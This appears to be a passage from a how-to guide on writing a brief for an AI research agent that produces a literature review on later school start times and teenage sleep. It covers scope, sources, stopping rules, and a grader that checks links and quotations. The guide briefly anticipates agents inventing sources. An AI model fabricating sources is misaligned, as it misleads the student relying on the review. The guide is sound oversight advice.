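Suppose the student starts with "Write a literature review on whether later school start times help teenagers sleep". She could add requirements indefinitely, but an article on specifications from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends less detail for research than for routine programming. For exploratory work, it advises setting boundaries, such as what evidence the result needs and which decisions a person must make, without prescribing the outcome. The student might write this:

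| Part | What she writes | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "This is for a thesis chapter on whether school districts should start later." | Some corrections, because the agent can make better guesses |
| Scope | "Include studies of pupils aged 13 to 18, from any country, published since 2000. Use a mixed-age study only if it reports this group separately." | Possibly a whole second review |
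| Sources | "Use peer-reviewed studies. Use earlier reviews to find studies, not as evidence for their results." | Time spent tracing claims to the original study |
| Criteria | "Choose at most 30 studies that measured sleep with wrist monitors or diaries. List their ages, country, design, sample size and change in sleep in a table." | Much of the first review, because she can check the scope at a glance |
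| Stopping rule | "Stop searching when two new sets of search terms find nothing that qualifies. If fewer than ten studies qualify, ask me before relaxing a criterion. After three failed revisions, give me the draft and list what failed." | Reading a report based on a compromise she wouldn't have made |
| Checks | "For each study, give a link and exact quotations for the ages and main result. Have a separate grader open every link and reject any quotation that is missing or doesn't support the entry." | Most of the time spent finding passages |

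The last row probably saves the most checking time. Suppose she needs two minutes to open a paper and find a result, but half a minute to compare a quotation with the claim beside it. Checking 30 studies then takes 15 minutes instead of an hour. She should still open about five of the papers to see whether the quotations are genuine and in context, which brings the total to 25 minutes. If the whole brief takes her 20 minutes to write, she still saves more time than she spends, because checking is 35 minutes shorter. She can also reuse most of the wording for her next review.

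If she knows of two relevant studies, she can also test the search by leaving them out of the brief and checking whether they appear in the table. If either is missing, she has reason to distrust the search. If both appear, she learns less, because the studies she knows are probably the easiest to find.

Several common additions aren't worth writing:

- **"Be thorough and accurate" or "verify every step".** A grader can't test these without a more specific criterion. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiments, similar instructions mostly just made agents reason for longer.
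- **"Do not invent sources".** The check on links and quotations is more likely to catch an invented source.
- **A list of search terms.** A capable agent can choose its own. The student should add one only if she knows an unusual term that the agent might miss.
- **A full set of headings.** She doesn't yet know which themes the studies will support, and can rearrange the sections later.
- **A rule for every possible conflict between studies.** It is easier to ask the agent to list the conflicts it finds and decide about them when she reads the report.
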